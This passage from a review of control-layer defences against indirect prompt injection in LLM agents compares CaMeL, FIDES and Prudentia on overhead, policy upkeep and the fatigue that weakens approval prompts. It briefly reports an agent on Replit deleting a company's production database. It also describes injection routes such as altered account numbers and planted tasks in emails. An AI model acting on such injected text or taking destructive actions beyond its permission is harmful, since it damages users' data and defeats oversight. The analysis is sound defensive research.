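The comparison does not include CaMeL or FIDES. Wang and colleagues judge them from their designs alone, classing CaMeL as unable to handle context-dependent tasks and FIDES as able to. They put Progent in the same class as FIDES, so the class is a poor guide to how many tasks a system will complete. Both CaMeL and FIDES could stop a payment to an altered account number if a policy required a trusted one. Neither could detect a false weather report, so the report could still influence any choice the plan and the policies leave open.

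### Extra time and tokens

Measurements of CaMeL's overhead on AgentDojo vary widely. *ToolFence* (2026) and *AttriGuard* (2026), which each propose a rival defence, found long delays. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) counted tokens on the median task and found a smaller overhead.

| Source | Model and conditions | Time without and with CaMeL | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ToolFence* | Qwen3-max, 200 cases | 6.3 s and 81.7 s (13 times) | not compared here |
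| *AttriGuard* | Gemini 2.5 Flash, under attack | 11.5 s and 165.5 s (14 times) | input 11 times, output 28 times |
| *AttriGuard* | Llama 3.3 70B, under attack | 14.2 s and 105.4 s (7 times) | input 4 times, output 7 times |
| *Indirect Prompt Injections* | GPT-4o, median task | not compared here | input 2.8 times, output 2.7 times |

In another comparison of defences, *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025), CaMeL took much less time, averaging 17.3 seconds and about 5,100 tokens per task. The average time ranged from 10.5 seconds in the office workspace to 41.8 seconds in the travel setting.

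Some of this spread probably comes from programs that fail and must be rewritten. *ToolFence* attributes CaMeL's delay partly to repeated code generation. Each retry requires another call to the planning model, and a few tasks with many retries raise an average much more than a median. The test conditions also differ. In the *AttriGuard* test, the undefended Gemini model often followed the injections and used tokens on the attacker's task, so the increase on legitimate tasks may be larger than the table shows.

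Even without retries, a task takes longer the more untrusted text it involves. Tallam and Miller estimate that the quarantined model can take more than ten seconds to process ten emails, at one to two seconds per call. That is a long wait in a customer service chat but hardly matters for a report an agent prepares overnight.

For computer use, Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL increased input tokens by 64% and output tokens 35-fold, from about 13,000 to 456,000. They attribute the larger increase in output to formatting answers so that the plan can process them, and to functions that describe the screen in words. Adding the check on page structure raised the bill for paid models from $5.40 to $11.57.

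Control layers that make few extra model calls are much faster. The design in *ToolFence* took 10.3 seconds in the test where CaMeL took 81.7, because ordinary code approves the tool calls that match an expected plan and a model reviews only the rest.

### Writing and maintaining policies

CaMeL's developers acknowledge, in a passage Willison quotes, that people must write and maintain security policies. AgentDojo's four simulated settings needed 28 policies. Tallam and Miller point out that a large organisation may have hundreds of tools, each with its own policy function in Python. They expect duplicated rules, inconsistent logic and no central place to audit the policies. For example, one mail tool might allow messages to contractors while another forbids them.

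They recommend a declarative policy language, such as the one used by Open Policy Agent, so that developers can write a rule like "share only within the company" once and apply it to many tools. Any correction or mistake in the rule then affects all of those tools. They also suggest graphical editors so that people who do not program can read and change the rules, though these people would still need to know which data flows are dangerous.

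Willison is "deeply nervous" about any design that makes end users think about security policies. He has worked on application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. He hopes for a version of CaMeL with well-chosen defaults and a clear interface. Wang and colleagues found that 10 of the 41 defences depend on people to state what they want by writing policies or approving data transfers. They leave open whether users are willing and able to do this.

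*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 21 systems, 16 of which let people configure what an agent may access, and found that these settings drift towards wider access. Users have an immediate reason to add a permission when the agent cannot finish a task, but no such reason to remove it afterwards. The paper gives the example of an agent on the coding platform Replit that deleted a company's production database in July 2025. Progent's generated rules avoid this drift because they apply to only one task, but every request needs a new policy.

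### How approval becomes a habit

When a policy cannot settle a case, the system usually asks the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 systems and ranked them as the control that demands the most of users.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the action was approved automatically, which some users allow because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. In an overlapping group of 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The reports cover file incidents in general, not prompt injection specifically. They also cannot show how often approval works, because incidents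 that careful users prevent go unreported.

Anthropic's test of auto mode provides more direct evidence, since developers refused clearly dangerous commands far less often than the automatic reviewer would have.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe, because every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Suppose an agent proposes ten harmful calls in a month. If a selective rule refers eight of them to a reviewer, who stays alert because he sees few requests, he catches 90%, or about seven. If every call is referred, he sees all ten harmful ones but is tired and catches only half, or five. These numbers are invented, and the paper's own results also come from a model of fatigue rather than a study of real reviewers. The example still shows why a developer cannot treat human approval as a reliable last resort that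 can be used without limit.

An attentive user may also lack the information to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the evidence needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. A confirmation prompt for sending `summary.pdf` to Julie does not show that the summary draws on a confidential salary file. The paper also cites research in which people rarely noticed that an attacker was using their agent to deceive them.

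### Counting approvals instead of lost tasks

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), who include several of FIDES's developers, argue that the usual comparisons overstate the drawbacks of a control layer. They say these comparisons require the protected agent to finish without help but let the unprotected one take any action. In practice, many products make the unprotected agent ask first. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, runs read-only tool calls by itself and asks the user about the rest.

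They therefore count a task as completed only if the agent needs at most k approvals. When k is zero, the agent has to work alone, and when there is no limit, the measure is the ordinary utility score. They also add up the approvals needed across all completed tasks. An ordinary agent needs approval for every consequential call, while an agent with labels needs it only when a call fails a policy check.

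Their own system, Prudentia, adds three things to FIDES. It tells the planning model which policies apply to each tool and the conversation's label. It requires the model to explain why it needs hidden text before reading it. It also lets the model ask the user to *endorse* the text, which relabels it as trusted so that later calls need no separate approval.

The table gives the AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini.

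| Agent | Approvals in completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic planner with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

By this measure, labels reduce the user's work as well as blocking attacks, but the result depends on the model. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals against 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

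These figures probably understate how often a real user would see a prompt, because they leave out failed tasks, in which the agent often repeated calls that the policy refused. Kolluri and colleagues reason that a person would notice the lack of progress and stop the run, but they would have to answer some prompts first. No real users took part, and the security result assumes that the simulated reviewer stops every injected call.

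The argument also depends on what a company would use instead. Labels allow more independence than an agent that asks before each email. Compared with an agent that acts without asking, such as Claude Code in auto mode, adding a control layer still means fewer completed tasks or more interruptions.

Data-independent tasks can require no approval prompts. On WASP, where the user asks only to post a comment or upvote a post, Prudentia needed no approvals, while the basic agent averaged between 1 and 3.7 per task. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent in every test, because the injections often distracted the basic agent. On simulated Reddit pages with o3-mini, Prudentia completed 58.3% of tasks and the basic agent 25.0%. A control layer can therefore increase task completion under attack, even if it lowers completion on clean data.

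### How much better planning models could recover

Developers of these systems often reply that better models will reduce the loss of utility. Better models do fail fewer tasks because of confusion. With the same policies, FIDES completed 41% of tasks in the travel setting using GPT-4o and 68% using o1.

Costa and colleagues' classification gives a rough estimate of how many tasks better models could complete under FIDES. They expect a perfect planner to complete every data-independent task under their policies, which would be 75% of tasks averaged over AgentDojo's four settings, compared with 60.8% for FIDES with o1. The limit is somewhat higher in practice because some data-dependent tasks need no protected action. Without policies, a perfect planner would complete 100%. Better models can therefore recover much of what FIDES loses today, but the rest of the loss is due to the policies.

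CaMeL's results suggest a similar upper limit. If a better planner fixed all 22 faulty programs in the test with Claude Haiku 4.5, and the policies allowed them all, CaMeL would complete 71 of the 97 tasks (73%) instead of 49. Prudentia's gain over FIDES suggests that a planner that takes the policies into account could also complete some of the 26 tasks the policies blocked.

On the industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced utility more for Claude Fable 5 than for the older GPT-4.1.

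### What the proposed remedies give up

Teaching the planner about the policies doesn't weaken security, because the checks on its calls stay the same. Other remedies change what the software allows or what the user has to notice.

Kolluri and colleagues illustrate endorsement with an email that lists ten jobs. Endorsing the email takes one decision instead of the ten needed to approve each tool call. But if an attacker has added an eleventh job to the text, the user has only one chance to spot it, before the agent proposes a specific recipient or amount. With separate approvals, the user would see the harmful call itself, though perhaps after clicking through ten harmless ones. The better choice depends on how carefully people read, which the simulated approvals do not test. Prudentia has no equivalent of endorsement for releasing private data, because whether a release is acceptable depends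 on where the data is going.

Tallam and Miller propose three levels of risk for CaMeL. Reading calendar events or other low-risk data would need only a basic check on where the data came from. Changes within the user's own environment would need a light confirmation if any argument is untrusted. Emails, bank transfers and other irreversible or externally visible actions would need the full checks and multi-factor approval. They say such schemes preserve over 90% of legitimate work and block all simulated attacks, but the source they cite is a general guide to access control, not a test of agents.

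The levels save attention only if someone assigns each action to the right one. Tallam and Miller's middle level includes moving a file to a shared folder, although that can expose the file to everyone with access to the folder. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* suggests setting the level for each specific action, so that reading a project file happens automatically but running a command that changes system files does not. If a model makes that assessment after reading untrusted text, an attacker can try to influence the result.

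To reduce delay, Tallam and Miller suggest reusing plans for identical requests and replacing the quarantined model with ordinary code where the data has a fixed structure. Ordinary code is also safer, because it cannot follow a planted instruction. They report that these two measures cut token use and delay by up to half, but the tests are internal and unpublished. They also suggest processing many documents in one model call, for example to extract the amounts from 100 receipts. This weakens the isolation between documents, since an instruction in one receipt could change the amounts the model reports for the other 99.

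Better approval prompts might make the remaining approvals more useful. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the data's source and the labels the software has given it, neither of which an attacker can alter. Text written by the attacker could still mislead the user unless the prompt is designed to prevent this, and they leave that design to later work.

Companies can also test whether their reviewers pay attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. A low rejection rate proves little by itself, because most proposals may be sound. The paper also recommends inserting proposals with deliberate errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. The software blocks these test proposals even if the reviewer approves them.
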